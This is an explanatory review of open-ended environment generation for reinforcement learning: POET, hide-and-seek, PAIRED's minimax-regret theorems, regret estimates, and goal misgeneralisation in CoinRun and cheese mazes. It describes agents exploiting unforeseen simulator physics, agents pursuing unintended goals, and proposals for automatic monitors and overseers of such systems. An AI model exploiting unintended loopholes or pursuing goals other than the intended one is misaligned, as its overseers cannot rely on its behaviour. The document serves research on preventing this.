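In their first POET paper, Wang and colleagues wrote that such algorithms could potentially create new capabilities "without bound". Hughes and colleagues judge POET open-ended for a person trying to predict its courses, but only for a limited time. The courses are novel because mutations are random, and learnable because each mutation is small, which makes a course's ancestors a good guide to its features. One mutation can move the limit on stump height by 0.2, so ten can move it by up to 2.0, most of the way from flat ground to the 2.4 that counted as very hard. The next generation is therefore fairly easy to predict, but the tenth is much harder.

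Hughes and colleagues expect POET to plateau once its walkers can cross every kind of terrain it can generate. The original version's count of new courses did level off, and the Enhanced POET paper predicts the same for its version. But that count measures whether courses are new to the walkers, and a person might have stopped finding them surprising much earlier or later.

Hughes and colleagues consider the sequence of AdA agents that DeepMind saved during training in XLand. They argue that a person trying to predict what the next agent could do would keep seeing new skills, and that these appear in an order that makes sense because the curriculum selects tasks by how much the agent can learn from them. This novelty began to plateau after about a month, which they attribute to the limited variety of tasks and the size of the agent's network. They think AdA would almost certainly cease to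 be open-ended with ten times as much computation. They based these judgments on published results and did not measure any observer's predictions.

SPADE appeared later, but its published measurements allow a rough assessment. An observer predicting subject matter would have found little new in the later environments, because the mix of subjects stayed steady. An observer predicting difficulty would have noticed a change, because a growing share of the environments were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. That trend can't continue forever, since a share can't exceed 100 per cent. When SPADE ran without outside documents, its environments soon became repetitive.

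None of these systems has shown unlimited novelty, so a forecaster can expect a plateau. But a month of new skills before then may still matter, and knowing that a plateau will come gives little idea of what will appear before it.

### The hide-and-seek strategies that nobody expected

The best-known surprise from this kind of training came from a game of hide-and-seek with a few simple rules. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play it in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned +1 whenever all of them were out of sight and −1 whenever a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The agents received no reward for touching the objects. At the start of each game, the seekers had to stay still while the hiders prepared.

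The rooms and walls varied at random, but no generator adapted them to the agents. The task grew harder because the opponents were learning too. The seekers first learned to chase, and the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers then used ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps out of reach.

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end there, but two more strategies emerged late in training. The seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter. The physics allowed an agent to move a box while standing on it, which the designers had not recognised as a way to win. The hiders responded by locking the boxes before building their shelter. In its account of the work, OpenAI acknowledges that it did not know the environment supported some of these strategies.

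The designers wrote the environment themselves and still did not foresee what it allowed, so a public description of every rule is not enough to predict what agents will do. But the strategies were easy to understand afterwards, and Baker and colleagues consider the range of possible strategies in this game bounded.

The stage that agents reached also depended on the batch size, which is the amount of experience used for one update of the network. Agents trained with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 did not learn to defend against ramps within the allotted number of games, but agents trained with larger batches did. A researcher who had tried only the smaller batches would have seen neither the ramp defence nor the two surprises that followed it.

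OpenAI also trained agents without competition, rewarding them instead for reaching situations they had seldom visited. When the count of visited situations was based on everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, the agents rewarded for novelty moved objects around with no obvious purpose, while the competing agents built shelters that people could recognise.

### How much do repeated runs differ?

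Surprise is different from variation between runs. If every run of hide-and-seek ended with box-riding, the strategy would surprise the designers the first time but be easy to predict afterwards. If only some runs ended that way, even an experienced observer would have to estimate the chance of it happening in the next run.

Published results on environment generators give little evidence about how predictable the generated levels are. Researchers usually train several agents with each method, but mainly to measure how much test scores vary. The AntGoal curricula showed that good results don't require identical training, so similar scores could come from similar levels or from very different ones.

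*A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) shows how much the sequence of environments can matter. With a short training budget, agents trained on random sequences of six environments succeeded 10 per cent of the time. A longer budget raised their average to 63 per cent, but results still varied widely. A generated curriculum of six environments reached 100 per cent at every budget. The study compared one well-chosen sequence with many random ones, so it doesn't show how much an adaptive generator's own sequences would vary.

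Ecoffet and colleagues proposed an experiment to test how much of a run's outcome depends on early luck. Researchers would run a search for a fixed time, copy its complete state, continue the copies with different random seeds and measure how far they diverge. For a maze generator, they might compare wall counts, route lengths and the share of mazes that require a particular skill. If the copies stayed much closer together than runs started from scratch, early luck would explain most of the variation, and forecasts made partway through could be fairly reliable. If the copies diverged as far as runs started from scratch, luck would still be changing the course of training, and a forecaster would need to keep monitoring it. The experiment would take little compute for grid mazes but a great deal for a large language model.

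In PAIRED, robust PLR, AdA and SPADE, levels tended to become more demanding as the agents improved, because all four methods favour levels near the limit of an agent's ability. A forecaster can predict this trend with some confidence as long as the generator keeps finding suitable levels, but cannot tell from it what the levels will contain. In the corridors-and-rooms example, difficulty rose equally in both runs.

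Average training scores can be even more regular and tell us less. As Obando-Ceron and colleagues formulate it, the agent in round k trains to increase

J_k(θ) = E_{ℓ∼p_k}[J(π_θ; M_ℓ)]

which is its average return over the levels ℓ that the curriculum currently supplies. (Here θ stands for the agent's weights.) If a generator always looks for mazes that the agent solves half the time, the training score may stay near 0.5 while the routes grow from ten steps to a hundred. Anyone could predict that score without learning anything about the mazes. OpenAI found a similar problem in hide-and-seek, where a team's reward does not show whether both sides are improving or neither is.

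### Ways to steer the generator

People who can't predict the output well enough may still be able to restrict it. Sheth and colleagues suggest several ways to do so as directions for research, not as finished solutions.

A budget for novelty or complexity limits how much each artifact may differ from the last. This gives people time to examine changes, but many small steps can still add up to a large one, as POET's mutations do. A budget also needs a measure that captures the differences that matter. XLand has such a measure for its goals, but the amount of changed text is a poor measure for computer programs, because changing a single character can completely change what a program does.

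Constrained search limits how far the system can explore rather than how fast. For example, the system might explore only within a small distance ε of behaviour that people already consider safe. If the set of safe examples stays fixed, the system will eventually run out of new things to try. If each approved discovery joins the set, the boundary moves outwards, and small steps can again add up to a large change.

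People could also inspect the artifacts and decide which should be allowed to influence the next round. They can't inspect everything, so Sheth and colleagues propose that inexpensive automatic monitors screen all the artifacts and pass doubtful cases to more capable reviewers. They also suggest overseers that learn alongside the system, but these overseers would also change, so they would need checking too.

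Sheth and colleagues worry that open-ended processes are hard to reproduce, but the remedies they discuss do not include logging and replaying the generator. Developers could save every level, the random seeds and regular copies of the generator and the agent. For environments written as code, this can allow an exact replay, provided the rest of the training software is also repeatable. Investigators could then find the level at which an unwanted behaviour first appeared, remove that level and rerun the training. But a log covers only what has already happened, and replaying one run does not establish what a different seed would produce.

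Researchers have tested parts of these ideas, mostly as ways to improve learning. POET's score limits and OMNI-EPIC's judge model filter what the generator produces. Minimax training collapsed in the robot-hopper experiment, which suggests that capping a generator's strength can matter a great deal. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an experiment in which human choices made a search for novelty more efficient, and they recommend testing whether such choices also make what the search produces safer.

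None of those tests measured whether steering prevents dangerous results. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a simple benchmark to measure this, in which a search has to find as many new ways of moving as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This is difficult because the search has to identify a bad option before testing it. Methods for safe exploration already exist for agents with a fixed task, and Sheth and colleagues suggest adapting them but report no experiment that does so.

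### Must safety cost speed or novelty?

Sheth and colleagues assert that an open-ended system can't maximize speed, novelty and safety at once, and that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Suppose a generator writes 10,000 environments a day and its reviewers can check 100. The developers can give up speed by slowing the generator to 100 a day, safety by leaving most environments unchecked, or novelty by making the environments so similar that a small sample represents the rest.

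The example depends on a fixed capacity for review. If a reliable automatic checker could inspect all 10,000, safety would improve with no loss of speed or novelty. Sheth and colleagues don't define measures of these three quantities or prove that they must conflict. They cite OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days and whose registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. These figures are consistent with growth outpacing security work, but without a comparison to a slower project, they don't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable. Many of the vulnerabilities may also have been ordinary mistakes. The claim is more convincing as a warning about limited time and staff than as a general law.

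### The case that varied training makes agents more reliable

Other researchers see open-ended generation as a way to make AI safer, because an agent that has practised in many unusual situations may cope better with the next one. Some experiments in small worlds support this, notably PAIRED's with simulated robots and robust PLR's with racing cars.

Sheth and colleagues accept that this is an important benefit. They reply that the same processes can also produce failures that are harder to predict as a system moves beyond the conditions it was evaluated in, so safety analysis is still necessary. The caution is reasonable, but they give no experiment in which varied training made an agent's failures harder to predict than fixed training did.

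The robustness argument is about how well the finished agent performs, while the unpredictability argument is largely about the path training takes. Two runs might generate quite different mazes and still produce agents that succeed equally often on new ones. Researchers would have to compare the agents maze by maze to find out whether they also fail on the same ones, since two agents that each solve 80 per cent could fail on entirely different mazes.

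## What do minimax-regret guarantees promise, and when do they fail?

Comparing two agents maze by maze doesn't show how they would perform on untested mazes. Researchers need a mathematical guarantee to draw conclusions about those, and the standard one fails when a generator responds to the agent. PAIRED came with a replacement that uses minimax regret. It is stronger than the standard guarantee in one respect, but it depends on conditions that real training runs seldom meet.

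### The ordinary generalisation bound

Suppose that n training levels come independently from a distribution p, and that returns lie between 0 and 1. Let Û(π) be a policy's average return on those levels and U_p(π) its expected return on a new level from p. If training chooses among N possible policies, then with probability at least 1 − δ every one of them satisfies

U_p(π) ≥ Û(π) − √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

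The square root is a safety margin that shrinks as n grows, because lucky and unlucky levels cancel out. It grows with N, because among many candidates some will look good by luck. With a million policies, 10,000 levels and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.03. A network with only 1,000 weights of 32 bits each can represent up to 2³²⁰⁰⁰ policies, so the same margin would take about 12 million levels. Sharper bounds exist for neural networks, but the standard ones still assume that the training levels are independent of each other and that the test levels come from the same distribution.

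A responsive generator breaks both assumptions. Similar bounds exist for sequences in which each draw depends on earlier ones, which partly makes up for the loss of independence. But such a bound would apply to how well the agent's successive policies did on whatever the generator was supplying at the time, not to how the final policy will do on a different distribution.

The second problem is more serious. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy's average return can differ between two distributions of levels by as much as their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of levels. If a hazard appears in half the training levels and a tenth of the real ones, that distance is at least 0.4. An average return of 0.9 in training then could not guarantee more than 0.5 in use.

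### A guarantee about the worst level

Suppose instead that a policy's regret is at most ε on every level in the family Θ. Then for any distribution q over those levels,

E_{θ∼q}[U(π, θ)] ≥ E_{θ∼q}[max_{π′} U(π′, θ)] − ε

This holds because an average of numbers that are all at most ε can't exceed ε. The bound doesn't require knowing q, and it doesn't depend on how the training levels arose. If ε is 0.1, the agent's average reward will be at most 0.1 below what it would get by playing every level perfectly, whatever mixture of levels it meets.

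Theorem 1 in the PAIRED paper turns low regret into a claim about success. It has three conditions:

- Every achievable return is either a failure, between F_min and F_max, or a success, between S_min and S_max, and any success is worth more than any failure.
- The gap between the worst success and the best failure, S_min − F_max, is larger than the spread of returns within either class.
- Some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

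Dennis and colleagues prove that a minimax-regret policy then succeeds on every solvable level. Let C be the gap between the two classes. A policy that succeeds wherever possible may still succeed slowly, but the spread within each class is less than C, so its regret is below C on every level. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore also below C. A policy that fails a solvable level has regret of at least C on that level, so it can't be a minimax-regret policy.

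The reward in the PAIRED mazes does not meet the second condition. Reaching the goal earns between 0.1 and almost 1, depending on the time taken, and failure earns 0. The spread among successes is therefore about 0.9, while the gap between failure and the slowest success is only 0.1. Suppose the best possible returns in two mazes are 0.95 and 0.5, and an agent has to choose between two policies. The first policy solves both mazes but earns only 0.2 in the first maze, for a maximum regret of 0.75. The second plays the first maze perfectly and fails the second, for a maximum regret of 0.5. Minimax regret selects the second policy, even though it fails a solvable maze. A reward with a gentler time penalty, such as 1 − 0.4 × (M/T), would satisfy the condition if we ignore discounting.

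If policies can act at random, minimax regret can select one that sometimes fails. In the five-level example from the first section, it selected a steady policy that scores 75 on every level over five others that each fail one level and score 100 on the rest. Dennis and colleagues point out that the steady policy isn't the best on average under any fixed distribution of levels, because at least one of the others always averages 80 or more. Minimax regret also stops selecting the steady policy if the agent can pick one of the other five at random before each attempt. That agent averages 80 on every level, so its largest regret is 20, compared with 25 for the steady policy, but it fails one attempt in five. Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out, because it treats each policy's result on a level as a definite success or failure. Neural-network policies usually choose their actions at random during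 training.

### Why equilibrium produces a minimax-regret policy

The results so far describe a minimax-regret policy but not how training would find one. The connection between training and such a policy is the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED's protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if the three networks are at a Nash equilibrium and the antagonist and adversary are also playing their best joint strategy against the protagonist. We can then treat the antagonist and adversary as one player in a two-player zero-sum game, where the protagonist's loss is its regret. An equilibrium strategy in such a game minimizes a player's worst-case loss.

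The minimax-regret guarantee requires the adversary and antagonist to play a best joint strategy, because a Nash equilibrium alone is not enough. Suppose there are two solvable mazes, one easy and one hard. The protagonist and antagonist both play the easy maze perfectly and fail the hard one, and the adversary always builds the easy one. The adversary gains nothing by switching, because the antagonist would fail the hard maze too, and neither agent gains by learning the hard maze, because the adversary never builds it. This is a Nash equilibrium, yet the protagonist fails a solvable maze. Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which means little if the antagonist is weak.

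Two variants gave the antagonist role to whichever agent was currently doing best, to prevent the antagonist from coordinating with the adversary over time. Both produced less complex mazes and weaker transfer than the original method, although their agents could still solve some of the difficult test mazes.

For replay, Jiang and colleagues analyse a game between one student and two teachers. One teacher chooses levels with maximum regret and supplies a fraction p of the training, and the other supplies the rest at random. They prove that, at a Nash equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret is no more than

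2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

above the lowest achievable, where B⁻ and B⁺ are the smallest and largest possible returns. The random levels cause this excess by pulling the student towards unstructured mazes. With maze returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, the formula gives 1. No regret can be larger than that, so the bound guarantees nothing. At p = 0.95 it gives 0.1. The excess isn't just an artefact of a cautious proof, since for every p some environments come within a constant factor of it.

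Robust PLR trains only on replayed levels, which in effect sets p to 1 and removes the excess. But the theorem assumes that the regret-maximising teacher can choose any level in the family, whereas a real replay store holds only levels that random search has found.

### Training may never reach equilibrium

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge. A standard example from game theory shows why. The agent controls a number x and tries to make the product xy small, while the generator controls y and tries to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both take small steps in their preferred direction at the same time,

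x ← x − ηy,  y ← y + ηx

then each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the pair is about 145 times further away after a thousand steps than it was at the start. Both players respond sensibly to each other and still spiral outwards. The algorithms that train maze agents are more sophisticated and may behave better, but steady learning on both sides doesn't ensure convergence.

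In 2025, Monette and colleagues addressed this problem in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*. They changed the generator's objective so that the generator has a single best response to each policy, and proved that their algorithm converges when the generator's gain is the agent's loss. This is an advance on theorems that assume convergence. But the agent is still a neural network with many local optima, so a proof of this type guarantees only that it reaches a point where small changes to its weights no longer help, and a much better policy may exist elsewhere. A generator that maximises learnability also doesn't meet the proof's condition, because its gain is not the agent's loss.

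To look for evidence that a run has stopped short of equilibrium, researchers could freeze the agent and train a new adversary and antagonist against it. Any regret they found would be a lower bound on the agent's worst-case regret. Finding none would prove little, because a stronger search might find some.

### Do the scores measure regret?

Even at equilibrium, the guarantee holds only if the generator maximises true regret. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the two usual substitutes for it, positive value loss and MaxMC. They took the best agent trained by replay with MaxMC in a simulator where robots navigate by laser distance readings. They gathered 2,500 levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1, and compared each level's scores with the agent's success rate on that level.

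MaxMC, one estimate of regret, had no correlation with learnability and a slight correlation with success rate. Positive value loss, another estimate, had a weak correlation with learnability, but it varied so much that mastered levels often received high priority. A good deal of training therefore went to levels the agent could already solve. True regret worked well where Rutherford and colleagues could compute it, so they blame the estimates and not the theory. They suspect the agent predicts its returns badly because it sees so little of each level.

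As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose three mazes look identical from the starting tile. The agent always earns the maximum of 0.9 in the first, earns 0.6 in half its attempts at the second, and never solves the third, where 0.8 is possible. Its average return across the three is 0.4, so it predicts 0.4 in each. For simplicity, suppose the prediction never changes during an attempt.

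| Maze | True regret | MaxMC | Average positive value loss | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Never solved | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Both regret estimates rank the mazes in exactly the wrong order, even though the agent's prediction is correct on average. Learnability is highest for the middle maze, which is a sensible one to practise on, but it is the same for the unsolved maze and the mastered one.

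Rutherford and colleagues built a method that selects training levels by learnability. By default it tests the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and trains on an equal mixture of these and new random levels. It outperformed domain randomisation, replay and ACCEL in four sets of environments. The method doesn't aim for minimax regret, however, so its success doesn't support the theorem.

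*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* returns to regret with a new score, maximised negative advantage (MNA). It uses the agent's value function V to look for promising positions that the agent then wasted. If V is exactly right and the environment has no randomness, then

Regret ≥ max_t ( r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^{t−1}r_{t−1} + γᵗV(s_t) ) − V(s₀)

Because the agent reached position s_t, some policy could repeat its moves and continue from there, so the best policy must do at least as well. For example, an agent might expect a return of 0.3 at the start, reach a corridor where it can expect 0.8, then wander off and earn nothing. Ignoring discounting, its regret is at least 0.5. The same attempt would score zero under positive value loss.

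In practice V is a learned estimate. If it is too high, the inequality can fail and an impossible maze may receive a high score. MNA therefore sets the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This removes impossible mazes, but it also removes solvable ones that the agent hasn't solved yet, which a worst-case guarantee needs to cover.

The paper tested MNA on mazes in which a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the goal and the agent must first find a key. Few random mazes require the key. Replay did extremely badly with MaxMC or positive value loss and much better with MNA. Sampling by learnability also did badly, so its advantage in the 2024 experiments did not carry over. A trained generator that builds the maze as the agent explores it did best. Its lead was greatest on larger mazes, though training with it took about four times as long as training with replay.

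*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) still uses positive value loss, one of the older scores, to stand in for regret, and reports better generalisation than replay and ACCEL on mazes and simulated walkers. The method also uses a known ordering of levels from easier to harder, which may explain part of the gain. An inaccurate score can evidently guide useful training, but the theorem needs a much more accurate one. If a score is within η of true regret for every policy and level, a policy that minimises the largest score has a worst-case regret at most 2η above the lowest achievable. In the three-maze example, MaxMC is wrong by 1.2 on the unsolved maze, so 2η is at least 2.4, which is too large for the limit to be useful.

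### Regret that no training can remove

Even with perfect estimates, regret would still compare the agent with the best policy for the particular level, and that policy may succeed only because it happens to suit facts the agent cannot know.

A family of environments might contain a guessing room and an ordinary maze. The room has two identical doors, with a prize worth 1 that the generator hides behind one of them, and the agent may open only one door. The best return is 1 in either version of the room, because always going left is perfect when the prize is on the left, and always going right is perfect when it is on the right. An agent that can't tell the versions apart averages 0.5 by guessing, so its regret stays at 0.5 however long it trains.

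Suppose the agent succeeds in two out of three attempts at the maze and earns 0.9 each time, so its average return is 0.6. The best possible return is 0.9, so its regret is 0.3. A generator that maximises regret always chooses the guessing room. The agent learns nothing there, and its regret in the maze stays at 0.3.

The agent already satisfies minimax regret, because its worst-case regret is 0.5 and no policy can lower it. Neither an agent that played the maze perfectly nor one that earned only 0.4 there would count as better. Beukman and colleagues identified this stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). Once the agent has done all it can on the levels with the most regret, their refinement fixes its behaviour in the situations those levels produce and starts a new regret game over the remaining levels. In the example, the agent would keep guessing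 between the doors and go on to learn the maze.

Scoring levels by learnability instead has the same problem. The agent wins in the guessing room half the time, so the room gets the highest possible score, 0.25, while the maze gets 0.22. A generator needs some way to tell a level the agent could learn to solve from one where half its attempts will always fail.

### Levels outside the family

These guarantees cover only the levels in Θ. If Θ contains only mazes without doors, a policy with zero regret on all of them may still fail at a locked door. Robust PLR's agents did well on Formula One circuits outside their family of training tracks, but no theorem predicted this.

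Adding levels to the family can raise the lowest achievable worst-case regret but never lower it, because a policy then has more levels on which it can do badly. For example, adding the guessing room to a family of mazes with a worst-case regret of 0.1 would raise the figure to 0.5, and the guarantee for the original mazes would weaken from 0.1 to 0.5.

A simulator may also represent the right kind of situation inaccurately. If every policy's return in the simulator is within e of its return in the corresponding real situation, the policy's real regret can exceed its simulated regret by up to 2e, because the simulator may overestimate the agent's return by up to e and underestimate the best alternative's return by up to e. The value of e is zero for a hand-written maze but unknown for a learned world model.

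### How a curriculum can teach the wrong odds

An agent can also end up with a poor policy for the world it will work in even when the guarantee holds in full. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, which introduced the example of the overcautious car on icy roads, calls the cause curriculum-induced covariate shift. A generator that chooses levels because they are useful for practice changes how often hidden conditions occur, and the agent learns the altered frequencies.

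Suppose a hazard is present in 10 per cent of real levels but 50 per cent of training levels. The agent can't see the hazard directly, only a warning cue that appears in 80 per cent of levels with the hazard and 20 per cent of levels without it. The table gives the counts for 100 real levels and 100 training levels.

| | Hazard and positive cue | No hazard but positive cue | Chance of hazard after a positive cue |
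|---|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Real levels | 8 | 18 | 31% |

After a positive cue, an agent trained on the first row acts as though the chance of a hazard were 80 per cent, when the correct figure is about 31 per cent. The cue is equally reliable in both rows, and only the frequency of the hazard differs.

The difference matters if it changes what the agent should do. Suppose the agent always loses 5 points for slowing down, and loses 10 for driving at full speed if there is a hazard and none otherwise. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if the chance of a hazard is above 50 per cent. The trained agent slows down after every positive cue. Over 100 real levels, it loses 130 points for slowing down 26 times and 20 for the two hazards that the cue misses, a total of 150. An agent that always drove at full speed would lose 100.

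Yet slowing after a positive cue is the minimax-regret policy here. Its average regret is 1 point whether or not a level has a hazard. Always driving at full speed has no regret without a hazard but a regret of 5 with one. If nobody knew how common hazards were, following the cue would be reasonable. Anyone who knows that the rate is 10 per cent can do better, but minimax regret does not use that knowledge.

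Weighting the training levels differently can correct for this. Hazard levels are five times as common in training as in reality, so each counts for 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Each level without a hazard counts for 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The 40 positive cues from hazard levels then count as 8 and the 10 from other levels count as 18, so the chance of a hazard after a positive cue returns to 8/26, or 31 per cent. But large weights make learning noisy, and no weighting can make up for situations that the generator never produces.

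*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty* proposes a different correction, called SAMPLR. The generator still chooses the levels. At each step, the algorithm calculates a belief about the hidden facts from what the agent has observed and how often those facts occur in reality. It then samples a possible state of the world from that belief and simulates the result of the agent's action in that state. After a positive cue, the agent would learn from outcomes in which the hazard is present 31 per cent of the time. The paper proves that this preserves optimal behaviour under the real distribution. To use SAMPLR, developers need to know that distribution, be able to calculate the belief, and have a simulator they can set to any state.

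None of this is necessary if the agent can see the hazard plainly, just as a driver who can see ice doesn't need to know how common ice is. The generator can then show the hazard as often as is useful without distorting the agent's beliefs, although a network with limited capacity may still perform poorly in situations it rarely trains on.

### Staying close to real levels

Developers often have a sample of realistic levels but no formula for their distribution. In 2024, Garcin and colleagues proposed data-regularised environment design (DRED) for this situation. They found that existing generators could move the training distribution far from the intended one, and that agents then did worse on new levels from the intended distribution. DRED trains a generative model on the sample and draws new levels from it, which gives the agent more variety than the sample contains while keeping the levels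 close to realistic ones. In their experiments, agents trained this way did better on new levels than agents trained with adaptive sampling from a fixed set or with earlier generators.

DRED moves some way back towards the ordinary generalisation bound, which depends mainly on how closely training resembles use. DRED also depends on which real levels are sampled. A hazard that occurs in 1 per cent of real levels has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a random sample of 100. The generative model would then have no example of it, whereas a regret-maximising generator that could produce the hazard might have found it. Developers have to decide whether they are more worried about training on cases at the wrong frequencies or missing some cases entirely.

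### What remains provable when a language model writes the code

A language model that writes environments as programs makes the family of levels enormous. Programs of up to 2,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model handles, number about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for a vocabulary of 100,000. Liu and colleagues nevertheless prove an equilibrium result for an idealised version of SPADE, in which the designer's reward is simply the hint gap. Their proof makes these assumptions:

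- The set of possible environments is finite, and so is the set of policies that training can produce. Every environment that the designer uses is valid.
- Each environment has a fixed hint. With it, any policy does as well as the best policy that training could produce would do without it.
- For every policy that uses hints, training can produce another that does equally well on every environment without them.

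At any Nash equilibrium in which the players don't randomise between strategies, the hint gap is then zero everywhere, and the agent does as well on every valid environment as any policy that training could produce. Otherwise, one player could do better by changing strategy, which can't happen at an equilibrium. If the agent fell short on an environment that the designer was using, the agent could improve by switching to the policy that needs no hints. If it fell short on any other environment, the designer could do better by switching to that one.

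This conclusion is strong mainly because its assumptions are strong. Together, the second and third imply that a single attainable policy is best on every environment, which rules out trade-offs between environments. The second also implies that hints never do harm, but SPADE's smaller models often did worse with them. Even useful hints may not raise the return to the best attainable level. In the largest run, one hint raised the agent's average return on a puzzle from 0 to 1, while another raised it only from 0.30 to 0.65. The second assumption would require that no trained policy could achieve more than 0.65 on that puzzle.

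The real SPADE also differs from a minimax-regret game because most of the designer's reward comes from the difficulty target. A program that flips a hidden coin and asks for the result would keep the agent's win rate at about half and earn the full difficulty reward indefinitely. The designer and agent also share weights, so neither can change its strategy alone, which the definition of a Nash equilibrium assumes each can do. Liu and colleagues say they have not proved that the hint gap leads to an optimal curriculum.

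More modest guarantees are possible for single-question games, because SPADE's instructions require each program to include a function that returns the correct answer. Running that function and submitting its output can prove that a winning answer exists. The best return is then 1, and the agent's regret is 1 minus its average return, which repeated attempts can estimate to any desired precision. This regret is still relative to a player who knows the answer, so the hidden-coin program would still have a regret of 0.5. But the check would distinguish unsolved games from broken ones, which neither learnability nor the hint gap can reliably do.

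The ordinary bound also applies again after training if developers freeze both the agent and the generator, then have the generator write new programs independently of each other. Only one policy is being tested, so N is 1 and the large term for the number of policies disappears. With 1,000 programs and returns between 0 and 1, the agent's true average is no more than 0.04 below its measured average, with 95 per cent confidence. This holds however erratic the training was, but only for the programs that this frozen generator tends to write.

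## Does a generated curriculum make the agent's learned goal more or less predictable?

An agent's average return, however precisely measured, reflects its performance only on levels like those tested, and several goals may earn the same reward on those levels. Researchers therefore distinguish an agent's competence, such as its ability to get past obstacles, from its goal, the result its behaviour tends to bring about. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use "goal" in *Goal Misgeneralization* only to describe behaviour, without assuming that the network represents a goal internally or wants anything.

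Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one. A generated curriculum could prevent this by producing levels where the intended goal requires different behaviour from other goals the agent might learn. It could also teach wrong goals by rewarding the wrong behaviour in levels that nobody has read.

### The coin at the end of the level

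In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. A program generates the levels, so agents can't succeed by memorising a route, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end.

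Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but in every training level, the goals of getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had required the same actions and earned the same 10 points. The unintended behaviour earned a low reward in the tests, so it was not reward hacking.

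*CoinRun* (2023), a later report on the same game, shows why raw scores can mislead. Its agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

It was also hard to tell what the agents had learned instead. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent's value function predicted much higher returns at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible, and its predictions peaked at the end wall. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to move right, not to reach the wall that the value function rated highest.

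The failure was consistent across random seeds, so someone who had tested one trained agent could have predicted how the next would behave. Training scores alone would not have revealed the failure. In this case, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

An agent's own success can also create a situation in which two goals lead to different behavior. Shah and colleagues describe a grid game in which the agent gains points for apples, loses them when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields against the monsters. One agent trained in attempts of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In attempts of 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, and this agent then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained in attempts of 100 steps had experienced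 periods without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained in attempts of 200. A curriculum that lengthened the attempts as the agent improved might therefore have prevented the problem.

### Why regret should expose a wrong goal

Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes. A policy that always reaches the corner earns an average of 0.999, only 0.001 below the maximum, and training may never correct that gap. But in the one maze where the cheese is somewhere else, the policy's regret is 1. A generator that selects for high regret should find that maze and keep using it until the mouse goes to the cheese.

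Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn this argument into two theorems. They call a level distinguishing if a policy that is perfect for the rival goal, here reaching the corner, can fall more than some amount C short of the best return for the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β their share in use, and ε how far training stops short of its objective. With returns between 0 and 1:

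- If α ≤ ε, some policy whose average training return is within ε of the best pursues the rival goal perfectly in use, and falls more than βC short of the best return there.
- Every policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible falls at most ε short of the best return in use, whatever the mixture of levels.

If 1 per cent of training levels and all levels in use are distinguishing, with ε at 0.02 and C at 0.9, ordinary training could produce a policy that loses more than 0.9 in use. Under the same conditions, a minimax-regret policy could lose at most 0.02. The first theorem proves only that ordinary training permits the policy with the larger loss, not that training will produce it.

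Like the guarantees in the previous section, the second theorem covers only levels within the chosen family. In this form, it also assumes that the agent can see the whole level. If the agent can't, the bound is looser because some regret can't be removed by any policy, as in the guessing room. The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing levels.

### The cheese experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three games on a grid of 13 by 13 tiles. In the first, the cheese usually lies in the corner. In the second, it usually lies on a dish, so the rival goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse uses keys to open chests and earns reward only for the chests. Most of the third game's training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to pick up every key. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

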